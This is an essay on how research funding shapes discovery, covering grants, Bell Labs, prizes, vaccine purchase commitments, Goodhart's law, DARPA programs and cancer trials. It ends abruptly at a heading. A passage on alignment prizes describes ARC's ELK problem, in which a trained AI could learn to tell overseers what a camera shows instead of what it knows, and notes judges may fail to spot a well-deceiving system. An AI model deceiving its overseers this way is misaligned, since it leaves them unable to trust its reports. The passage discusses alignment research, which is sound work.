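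### How much freedom an ordinary grant allows

Scientists on ordinary grants have more freedom than their contracts suggest. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the grant, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years. The reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

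Such quiet disobedience seems fairly common. Eighty percent of scientists who applied unsuccessfully for a Pioneer Award pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway. But Capecchi said his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong results in time, and we don't hear from the scientists who took the same risk and lost their laboratories.

NIH grant renewals seem to discourage risky research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers were unusually successful or unsuccessful and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were 4 to 11 percentage points less likely to be renewed than the safest tenth. The penalty was larger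 for new investigators. Novel research was renewed more often, however, so reviewers may accept a new topic more readily than an uncertain result.

Some penalty for failure may be appropriate, since a funder shouldn't renew every failed project. But young scientists will notice the penalty when deciding what to propose, whether or not it is justified. Neal Lane, a former head of the National Science Foundation, told the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that pressure to identify outcomes discourages potentially path-breaking work.

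### Freedom with a purpose

The Hughes scientists could study almost anything in biomedicine. A funder with a particular goal needs researchers who are free to choose their methods but still care about the goal. Two laboratories managed this for decades: Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, part of Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC).

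The transistor came out of a deliberate search at Bell Labs. Mervin Kelly, the research director, wanted an electronic replacement for the telephone network's vacuum tubes, which burned out, and its mechanical switches, which wore out. In 1945 he set up a group of physicists, chemists and engineers to study solid materials. William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, had already designed a semiconductor amplifier, but it didn't work. In 1946 John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the effect it relied on, so the group largely stopped trying to build an amplifier and studied surfaces instead. In December 1947 Bardeen and Walter Brattain used what they had learned to make the first transistor.

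A manager who demanded a better amplifier every six months might have stopped the surface research. In a 1962 essay on the episode, Nelson, the economist who made the case for parallel paths, argued that no manager could have assigned the work in advance, because nobody knew whose help would be needed next. Even the group's leaders could be wrong. Shockley saw little need for large single crystals of germanium, so the chemist Gordon Teal grew them partly at night, with little support. The crystals turned out to be essential for making reliable transistors.

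The Cambridge laboratory waited even longer for results. Max Perutz began studying hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. In 1953 he found a way to work out its structure, and by 1959 he had a first rough picture of it. By then, James Watson and Francis Crick had discovered the structure of DNA while working in his small research unit. The unit grew into the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which opened in 1962 with Perutz as its chairman. In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler, who were trying to understand how the body makes so many different antibodies, invented a way there to produce unlimited amounts of a single one. Many of today's best-selling drugs are antibodies that grew out of this work.

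| | Bell Labs | Laboratory of Molecular Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Steady money | Telephone customers paid for it through their bills | The MRC funded the laboratory as a whole |
| Source of problems | A national telephone network that kept breaking down or running out of capacity | The structure of the molecules that living things depend on |
| Working groups | Small mixed groups inside a very large engineering organization | Small groups that shared equipment and ate in the same canteen |
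| Leaders | Kelly was a physicist who had worked on vacuum tubes | Perutz continued to spend most of his time on his own experiments |
| Hard to copy | A monopoly that could wait decades for a return | A new field with basic questions still open and few rivals |

AT&T's monopoly funded Bell Labs and also gave the company a reason to invest in basic research. A company with competitors has to worry that they will profit from its research, but AT&T expected to own the telephone network indefinitely. The US government broke up the monopoly in 1984, and Bell Labs' basic research shrank over the following decades. Money was not enough, though, since European governments also ran telephone monopolies and their laboratories never matched Bell Labs' record.

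Timing also helped both laboratories. Physicists had worked out the quantum theory of solids in the 1930s, and wartime radar research had produced much purer germanium and silicon. In 1948, two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a device very similar to Bell Labs' transistor. The world would probably have had a transistor within a year or two without Bell Labs. The strongest evidence for Bell Labs may therefore be its long series of inventions, including the solar cell and the charge-coupled device used in digital cameras, rather than the transistor alone.

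### Comparing whole institutions

We can't tell from two admired laboratories which of their features mattered. The sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth and his colleagues identified about 290 major discoveries in twentieth-century biomedical science in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, mainly from prizes and prize nominations. They then compared many institutions to see how those with several discoveries differed from those with few or none.

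The successful institutions tended to be fairly small. They employed scientists from different fields who talked to one another often, and their directors understood several of those fields well enough to criticize people's work while encouraging it. Institutions with many separate departments and layers of management did worse. The Rockefeller Institute in New York, which had the best record, organized itself around individual scientists' laboratories instead of departments. Hollingsworth argues that institutions usually add departments as they grow, and people then talk mostly to others in their own field.

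The comparison includes institutions that did not succeed, but a small institute with a famous director may still do well because of the scientists it attracts, or because early discoveries bring it money and independence. Prizes also favor discoveries by a few individuals over tools, datasets and large engineering projects. Bell Labs employed thousands of people and had many managers, which suggests that the size of each working group may matter more than the size of the organization.

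Hollingsworth counted discoveries of any kind, and the institutions he studied did not have to solve a particular problem by a deadline. His findings are therefore a better guide to designing the exploratory part of a program than the whole program.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to settle whether useful technology comes from directed or undirected research. The Defense Department was spending heavily on basic science and wanted to know what it was getting. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers traced the advances that had made about 20 weapons systems better than their predecessors. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in *Science* in 1967. Of 710 key advances, 91 percent were in technology and 9 percent in science. Nearly all the scientific advances came from research with a practical purpose, and only two of the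 710, or 0.3 percent, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which existed largely to fund undirected science, paid for its own study. In 1968 researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology published TRACES, which followed five innovations back to their origins: the videotape recorder, the birth control pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. Roughly 70 percent of the about 340 key events it identified were research with no practical mission.

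Much of this difference came from how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight went back about 20 years, mostly to the end of the Second World War, and treated older science as knowledge everyone already had. TRACES went back 50 years or more in some cases. It found that undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that about 90 percent of it was complete 10 years before the innovation.

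The time window can strongly affect the answer, even when every contribution is counted correctly. Suppose a technology depends on 60 undirected discoveries and 40 directed advances, and that 54 of the discoveries but only 4 of the advances are more than 20 years old. Undirected discoveries then make up 60 percent of all the contributions, but only 14 percent (6 of 42) of those from the last 20 years.

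The time window only partly explains the difference in results. Hindsight looked at improvements to weapons, many of which needed better engineering more than new science, while the TRACES researchers chose innovations that depended heavily on earlier scientific research. Each agency also got an answer that suited it. Sherwin and Isenson themselves wrote that the value of undirected science had been immense over 50 years or more. Neither study could show what would have happened without a given piece of research, or how much undirected research had produced nothing useful.

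Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps attempted a less partisan count in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease, then identified 529 papers that had been essential to them. In 41 percent of these, the scientists had not been pursuing a clinical goal. That figure seems more believable for medicine than the agencies' 0.3 and 70 percent.

For a funder with a deadline, the dates matter more than the percentages. If the innovations in TRACES are typical, a technology needed within ten years will rest mostly on undirected science that already exists, and new undirected research will mainly help people who come later. The surface research at Bell Labs produced a useful result in less than two years, but the physicists already knew which device they wanted and why the last one had failed.

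## What happens when funders pay for a stated result?

Bell Labs employed its physicists, so it could assign them to look for a replacement for the vacuum tube. A funder without a laboratory has to persuade outsiders to work on its problem. It can call for proposals on a set topic and pay the best applicants to begin. It can offer a prize and pay only whoever achieves the result. Or it can make an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy, at a price fixed beforehand, a product that does not yet exist.

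| | When the money arrives | Who bears the cost of failure | What the funder has to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Before the work | The funder | A topic |
| Prize | After success | The researcher | A result and a way to judge it |
| Advance purchase commitment | As the company delivers the product | The company | A product, a price and a quantity |

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

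Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics, but the agency also issues calls for work on subjects it considers neglected. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. Myers used software to score how similar the text of each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, then checked who applied across about 20 million scientist-call pairs.

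The average chance that a scientist would apply to a given funding call was about 1 in 1,800. Bigger budgets attracted more applicants, but the similarity between the call and a scientist's past work mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

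Myers estimated that it takes about four times as much funding to get a scientist to work on a topic one standard deviation less similar to their previous work. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The change in topic is small. Myers's example amounts to a scientist who has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys going on to test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, instead of one against dengue, also in monkeys.

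Yet NIH's first-year awards under the calls were far from four times as large as ordinary grants. They were only about 9 percent larger than ordinary grants in the same area, or 22 percent larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. NIH could pay so little extra because the calls mostly attracted scientists already working on related topics. Myers concludes that the calls may still be good value, since the scientists who answered them tended to be more productive.

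Switching is probably easier in some other fields. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a software researcher may need little more than a computer. But expertise and personal interest also discourage researchers from switching, so a funder that wants to build a new field may do better to fund students than to try to attract established professors.

### When the funder doesn't know what to ask for

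A call for proposals can also be too narrow. The US Air Force runs a grant program for small companies. Officials traditionally described exactly what they wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added an open competition, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. The two kinds of competition ran at the same time, and officials scored the proposals in the same way.

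*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared winners with losers, giving most weight to those near the cutoff. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. An open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defense contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 17 percent across the whole sample. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 9.

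A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it paid about $150,000 and an open award only $50,000. There was weaker evidence that a conventional award made companies more likely to win further awards from the same program. The Air Force did not want this, because some companies were living on such awards without producing anything the military used.

The open competition attracted younger companies, so Howell and colleagues checked whether its results simply reflected better applicants. Among 507 companies that had tried the conventional competition before entering the open one, an open award still raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional competition, awards also increased patenting more on topics that drew more varied proposals than on very specific topics.

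This is unusually good evidence about a funding rule, but the estimates are imprecise, and the later contract could have been for a different technology from the one in the proposal. An open award may have helped partly by introducing the company to a customer with a large budget. Rathje also works for the Air Force. In 2022, before the study appeared in a journal, Congress required every part of the Defense Department to hold open competitions for small companies, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

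Open calls suit a buyer with thousands of different needs, but a funder with one goal cannot accept whatever applicants happen to be building. It can still let them choose the method.

### The longitude prize

In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea to within half a degree. One method was to compare local time with a clock set to the time at the home port. The earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so on a six-week voyage the clock could gain or lose at most about three seconds a day. The other method was to compare the moon's position with printed tables. People had long known of both methods, but nobody had made either work well enough at sea.

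Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that the longitude prize did very little. Over the first 23 years its judges, later known as the Board of Longitude, individually rejected more than a hundred poor proposals and never held a formal meeting. They met in 1737 to consider John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker whose timekeeper had done well on a voyage from Lisbon. They agreed to pay him £500, half in advance so that he could build a better one, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. Harrison lived on such payments for about three decades, and spent 19 years on a third timekeeper that never became accurate enough.

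Burton and Nicholas (2017) give the prize more credit in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*. They argue that it attracted the key inventors, while the progress payments let them do the research. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Harrison came to London partly for the reward, but a carpenter could hardly have paid for thirty years of experiments in the hope of winning it.

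In 1764 Harrison's fourth timekeeper sailed to Barbados and met the strictest limit in the act. The board then recommended paying him £10,000 once he had explained how it worked, and the rest of the prize, minus what he had already received, once other makers could produce similar ones. Harrison protested that this changed the rules. The board had good reason to want copies, because one excellent watch is of little use to a navy with hundreds of ships, but Parliament should have written that requirement into the original act. After years of argument, Harrison got most of the money from Parliament.

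### Driverless vehicles and farm machinery

DARPA had an easier result to check. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best went a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

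DARPA's Grand Challenge cost the agency far less than the work it inspired, because universities and sponsors paid for most of the vehicles. It also recruited talent, and several leading competitors later worked on Google's driverless cars. But the strongest teams came from established robotics laboratories, and the 2005 teams benefited from the first attempt, as in other repeated competitions. For a harder race through mock city streets in 2007, DARPA gave eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance, much as the Board of Longitude had given Harrison money before he finished his work.

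The race was also only a step toward what the government wanted. Congress had set a goal of having a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015, and the military fell far short. A desert course without pedestrians or oncoming traffic could not show whether a vehicle was safe on an ordinary road.

*Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) offers better evidence than one famous race of what competitors would have done without a prize. It covers the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm machinery and other inventions between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period, the society rotated its prize categories on a strict schedule, so a given kind of machine came up because it was that machine's turn. If the society had instead picked fields that were already exciting, those fields would have seen more inventions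 whether or not the prizes worked.

The prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and these effects were especially clear under the rotation. Brunt and colleagues found that inventors switching from other work explained only part of the gain. Medals were particularly effective, perhaps because a farmer choosing a plow could trust the society's trials more than an advertisement. The prize money totaled only a little over £1 million in 2008 prices for the whole century, according to an earlier version of the paper by Lerner, Brunt and Nicholas.

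These inventors were improving machines that farmers already bought. Inventors may ignore a prize when they can earn more in the market. *Prestige and Profit* examined several thousand awards that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, at first only for unpatented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it and bypassed the society. A prize therefore adds more when a result is useful but hard to sell, as is often true of a safety method that everyone can copy.

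### A promise to buy vaccines

Economists developed the idea of an advance purchase commitment with diseases such as malaria in mind, whose victims are mostly too poor to pay prices that would cover a company's research costs. Donors first tried it on pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing several hundred thousand young children a year. A vaccine had been available in the United States since 2000, but it did not protect against some of the strains most common in Africa and Asia.

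In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for better vaccines. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover strains responsible for at least 60 percent of serious disease in the region where it would be used, including three named strains. Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply it for no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors paid another $3.50 for each early dose. The donors aimed for 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of that target.

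A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, could therefore earn an extra $225 million. This was enough to top up the price of the first 64 million of its 300 million doses, and it brought the average price to $4.25 a dose.

A simplified example shows how such a promise can change a company's plans. Suppose research costs $200 million and has a 40 percent chance of producing a vaccine. If the research succeeds, the company needs a $150 million factory to make 300 million doses, and each dose costs another $2 to produce. Without a promise, the company expects buyers to bargain the price down to $2.20, because once it has spent the research money, it will accept almost any price above its costs.

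| What the company expects | Gain from building the factory, once it has a vaccine | Average gain from starting the research |
|---|---|---|
| A bargained price of $2.20 | −$90 million | −$200 million |
| A guaranteed price of $3.50 | +$300 million | −$80 million |
| $3.50 and an extra $225 million | +$525 million | +$10 million |

At $2.20 the company would never build the factory, so it would lose everything it spent on research. A guaranteed $3.50 is enough for a company that already has a vaccine, but not for one that still has to find it. The extra $225 million is just enough to make the research worthwhile. If the research had only a 20 percent chance of success, the extra payment would have to be at least $700 million.

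The company also has to trust the donors, and Harrison's experience gives it reason to doubt them. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that they will go back on their word before it builds the factory, its average gain of $10 million becomes an average loss of $11 million.

The real companies were much closer to the middle column of the table. GSK and Pfizer had designed their vaccines and begun testing them before the donors made their promise. In 2010, each signed up to supply 30 million doses a year. Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that the donors were giving two rich companies a large bonus for research they had already done. The economist Michael Kremer, who had helped develop the idea, and two colleagues replied that the purpose in this case was to get factories built. They found that use of the vaccine in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five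 years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

That comparison suggests the commitment sped up supply, although the two vaccines differ in other ways. It is much weaker evidence that the commitment sped up research. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, developed a new vaccine and began selling it under the commitment in 2020, for $2 a dose. But the institute had also received years of development grants, so the promise of sales was not the only reason it succeeded. Nobody has yet used a large purchase commitment to obtain a vaccine that scientists did not know how to make.

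### A test that both sides accept

Prizes and purchase commitments only work if the funder can write down in advance what counts as success, and if someone other than the winner can check it. The Grand Challenge did this by timing vehicles on a set course. The vaccine donors needed several pages of technical requirements and an independent committee. Parliament forgot to say how an inventor should prove that others could copy his method, which led to years of argument.

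A written test also lets a researcher risk her own money on a prize. She needs to know that the judges will not ask for something else after she has worked for five years. A grant lets her start before anyone agrees on what a solution would look like, and the funder can change its mind as it learns. Unless the test is very clear, she will sensibly prefer a grant, even one smaller than the prize.

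Paying for a stated result is awkward in AI alignment, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding one. Suppose a funder offered $100 million for a training method that makes very capable AI systems honest. If the judges cannot tell an honest system from one that deceives them well, they cannot know whether to pay.

### Prizes for alignment research

One way around this is to ask for something narrower. In 2022, researchers at New York University and elsewhere launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entries were easy to judge because the organizers could run each one on models of different sizes. They awarded eleven prizes of $5,000 and none of the larger ones. Google researchers soon tried the eleven tasks on a bigger model and found that on six of them, performance fell and then recovered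 as models grew. The winning entries had met the terms, but much of what they showed was true only of the models available at the time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, chose a much harder problem for its own contest that year. It wanted a way to train an AI system to answer honestly about things the system knows but people cannot see, a problem called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In ARC's example, a system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The system's internal calculations might register the theft, but if its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it may learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe.

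In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $5,000 for an entry that withstood every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it did not solve the problem. A sufficiently promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. ARC awarded the prizes at its discretion and admitted that the rules were not fully precise.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ELK contest received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC had a counterexample to every main family of winning ideas. One idea was to penalize a system if its answers changed a lot when its internal state barely changed, since the real world usually changes gradually. ARC replied that the system might store its knowledge as something like sentences, so adding the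 word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse a sentence's meaning.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. Later in 2022, ARC published a paper on how to make good estimates by assuming that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. At the time, it called this problem central to its approach to ELK. None of the winning proposals appears to have developed into a solution by 2026.

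The contest may have helped more with recruitment, which ARC had named as a major purpose. Adam Jermyn, then an astrophysicist, and Sam Marks, then studying mathematics, won prizes and later joined the AI company Anthropic to work on understanding and overseeing models. Jacob Hilton, another winner, later joined ARC. They might have made these moves without the contest. Many of the other winners, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, already worked on AI safety. ARC's prizes, like NIH's calls, therefore seem to have reached mainly people already close to the topic.

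## Do fixed targets push research toward what is easy to demonstrate?

A funder that pays for a stated result has to pick one that somebody can check. Researchers then have a reason to reach it by the easiest route, which may do little for the problem the funder cares about. Critics of prizes, milestones and performance reviews often make this complaint. Economists have worked out when it should be true, but the evidence from actual research is mixed.

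### Work that earns credit and work that doesn't

When a job has several parts, performance pay affects which parts people attend to, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) pointed out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Economists had usually treated it as a way to make people work harder. The paper discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina had cheated by giving her students the answers.

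In the model, a worker divides her attention among tasks, so spending more time on one makes her less willing to spend time on the others. Suppose her employer can measure one task but not another. He can then encourage the unmeasured task only by rewarding the measured one less. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employer can measure everything else well. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage and divide it as the employer asks.

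We can apply the same reasoning to a researcher with one unit of effort. She puts *a* into work that is easy to demonstrate and the rest, *b*, into foundational work. Suppose the total value is √*a* + 2√*b*. Both kinds of work then have diminishing returns, and foundational work is worth twice as much for the same effort. She will divide her effort to earn the most credit, and the credit may not match the value of the work.

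| Credit for foundational work, relative to demonstrable work | Effort on demonstrable work | Effort on foundational work | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double (matches its value) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Giving both kinds of work equal credit reduces the total value by only 5 percent, even though it gets their relative worth wrong by a factor of two. Giving foundational work no credit reduces the value by more than half. A rough measure of foundational work may therefore be far better than none. Extra effort is a poor substitute, because a researcher working only on demonstrations would have to work five times as hard to produce the original value of 2.24.

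But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier, the employer should reward the measured task more. A team that builds a working robot, for instance, may find out which basic problems are holding it back. So whether a target does harm depends partly on whether researchers learn something they need to know from the demonstration.

Even a good measure can deteriorate once people have a reason to manipulate it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim, now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make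 social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

The teacher who gave out the answers illustrates Campbell's law, because her students' scores no longer showed what they knew. A teacher who honestly drills her class in basic arithmetic and neglects essays illustrates the multitask problem, because the scores are accurate but incomplete. Neither principle predicts how large the damage will be, and some measures stay reliable under pressure. For example, the laboratories in the Human Genome Project could hardly fake a DNA sequence that others could check.

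### A speech system that met its targets

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program to build a computer that could understand connected speech, in which words run together without pauses. Lawrence Roberts, who had managed the ARPANET project, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words and a limited subject, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Roberts committed $3 million a year and planned to fund a second five years.

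The advisers drew up a detailed list of targets. *Report on 1977 ACL Panel on Speech Understanding and Computational Linguistics* (Petrick, 1977) reproduces the list beside the results of one company, BBN. Carnegie Mellon University's best system, Harpy, did much better than BBN's.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | BBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | 5 | 3 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,097 words |
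| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Average number of words that could come next | No figure, but "highly artificial syntax" allowed | About 10 | About 196 |

The last row explains much of the difference. Harpy compared each sentence with a fixed network of permitted word sequences, all of them requests about a collection of research abstracts. With about 10 possible words at each step, there are roughly 750,000 possible six-word sentences, compared with about 57 trillion when there are 196. These figures are rough because another way of counting put Harpy's average at 33 words per step, though that would still allow only 1.3 billion sentences.

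At a 1977 panel, someone asked why Carnegie Mellon had done so much better than its rivals. Panelists from three of the groups, including Carnegie Mellon, mentioned its more restrictive grammar and perhaps simpler subject, but also credited its efficient programs and better planning. Carnegie Mellon could process ten sentences an hour and BBN only ten a night, so Carnegie Mellon could learn from many more examples. Donald Walker of the Stanford Research Institute said the emphasis on results had been good in some respects but had made it impossible to follow many promising research paths.

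The targets explicitly allowed an artificial grammar, so Harpy's use of one was within the rules. But they set no minimum difficulty for the language, so a 5 percent error rate was weak evidence of how well the system would cope with ordinary speech. Results from Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, give some idea of how much the grammar mattered. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Hearsay-II's rate of misunderstood sentences rose from 16 to 26 percent when the researchers gave it a more complex grammar.

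Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, considered the program a rare case of AI researchers keeping a five-year promise on time and within budget. He attributed this largely to a series of "throw-away" systems, each deliberately ignoring part of the problem so that the group could learn about the rest. One of these, Dragon, treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. Harpy borrowed from it and added a faster search, which dropped unlikely interpretations as it moved through a sentence. Dragon's inventor, James Baker, later founded a company with his wife Janet that released one of the first general dictation programs for continuous speech in 1997. The target allowed a narrow solution, but its five-year deadline also left time to build systems that nobody intended to demonstrate at the end.

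Reaching the target did not lead DARPA to fund the planned follow-on program. The National Research Council explains that nobody had fully worked out at the start how to test the systems, so researchers and officials could disagree about whether Harpy had passed. Some of DARPA's own managers thought the original program had failed, and the agency's director at the time was George Heilmeier, who demanded concrete milestones. When the panel met, nobody there knew of a current government contract specifically for speech recognition. DARPA did not return to the subject on a large scale until 1984.

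The panelists knew the systems well, so their account of how Harpy succeeded is probably reliable. They were less able to say what they would have discovered without the targets. One of them, William Woods of BBN, even wished for more intermediate results to show, which he thought might have kept the sponsors interested.

### A vehicle that had to perform in public

DARPA returned to speech research as part of Strategic Computing, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar program to advance machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, was mainly interested in general technology such as faster computers and machine vision. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, believed that a "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing, and that DARPA had to promise particular military uses to get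 a larger budget. Kahn thought this was something of a fool's errand when the technology was so uncertain, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper's approach won, and each military service got an application, which for the Army was a self-driving vehicle.

According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the vehicle was supposed to bring the new technologies together, let researchers test their ideas outdoors, and pass a series of public demonstrations. The demonstrations came to take priority over the other two purposes. In late 1984 DARPA added one for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The contractor, Martin Marietta, no longer had time to risk experimental equipment, so it bought most of the components off the shelf,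 including an image processor that was not particularly good but was available immediately.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, which is slower than most people walk. The rules allowed it to drive without vision up to a quarter of the time, and it used its vision for 870 meters. In November it had to go faster, take a sharp curve and turn around. DARPA then added a yearly preview of the next demonstration, so the engineers always had another one to prepare for.

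The research meant to supply the vehicle's vision started late. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received its contract in August 1985, three months after the first demonstration, and three other contractors did not receive theirs until 1986. Roland and Shiman write that contracting had reversed the program's priorities. But the delay was mostly a failure of paperwork and would have happened even if DARPA had never scheduled a demonstration. The deadlines had more effect on what Martin Marietta built in the meantime.

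The demonstrations also showed the engineers where their methods failed outdoors. A road-following method from the University of Maryland had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors the vehicle sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the tarmac made the camera images hard to interpret, as did shadows and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles. The engineers soon realized they would need different methods for different conditions. A slow drive down a nearly straight road was a sensible first step, since a vehicle that cannot manage that has no chance on open ground. The schedule probably did more harm than the easy course, because it left the engineers little time to act on each test's results.

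Roland and Shiman worked from interviews and internal documents, although DARPA never gave them complete access and stopped funding their work before they finished. They provide good evidence that deadlines changed the engineers' choices on this vehicle. We cannot tell from one project whether a less public one would have achieved more, or whether Congress would have paid for it.

### Cancer trials that finish quickly

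The best estimate of how large such a distortion can be comes from the drug industry. In a 2015 article in the *American Economic Review*, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams asked whether companies avoid research that is slow to show results. To get a cancer drug approved, a company has usually had to show that it helps patients live longer. People with advanced cancer tend to die sooner, so trials on them can finish sooner. One trial for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for about 13 months, while one for prostate cancer that had not spread took about nine years of follow-up.

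A long trial is expensive and leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before testing a drug on people. Without an extension, a company that spends three years on trials could have up to 17 years of protected sales, while one that spends 15 years would have at most five. A company may also have impatient managers or investors.

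Budish and his coauthors compared the number of trials across about 200 combinations of cancer type and stage. When the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer trials. This could have other causes, such as greater demand for drugs among the sickest patients, so they looked separately at leukemia and other blood cancers. Regulators had long accepted early signs such as blood counts for these cancers, so a company could test a drug fairly quickly even if the patients would live for many years. Among these cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. The association was also weaker among publicly funded trials.

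This is strong evidence that delay discourages research, because the pattern is weaker where the delay is shorter. The comparison is imperfect because blood cancers differ from other cancers in many ways. Budish and his coauthors also estimated that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. That figure is much less certain, because it depends on how much the missing trials would have helped patients.

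Survival was an excellent target in this case, since it is what patients want, but it still distorted research because it took so long to measure. An earlier measure can remove the delay, but then someone has to check that it predicts the real result. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a sign of danger. When researchers later ran a large trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients taking a placebo.

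### Racing to publish protein structures

Researchers can also rush when no funder has given them a deadline. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of its precision and its fit to the experimental data. Whoever publishes first gets more of the credit. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received about 20 percent fewer citations.

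Hill and Stein predicted how much attention each protein structure would attract, using only what people knew before the work was finished. The most promising proteins drew the most competitors, and teams finished these structures faster but at lower quality. The quality might have been lower because important proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at large publicly funded groups whose job was to determine many structures, and who cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was much weaker in those groups.

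Few studies of research incentives have such an objective measure of quality, and the comparison with the public groups makes it likely that racing was a cause. However, the races came from competition for credit, so they resemble a fixed target only when the funder rewards whoever gets there first. Speed also has some value, because other biologists can start using a rough structure immediately and somebody can improve it later, although the second team will get less credit.

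### Assessing a whole country's research

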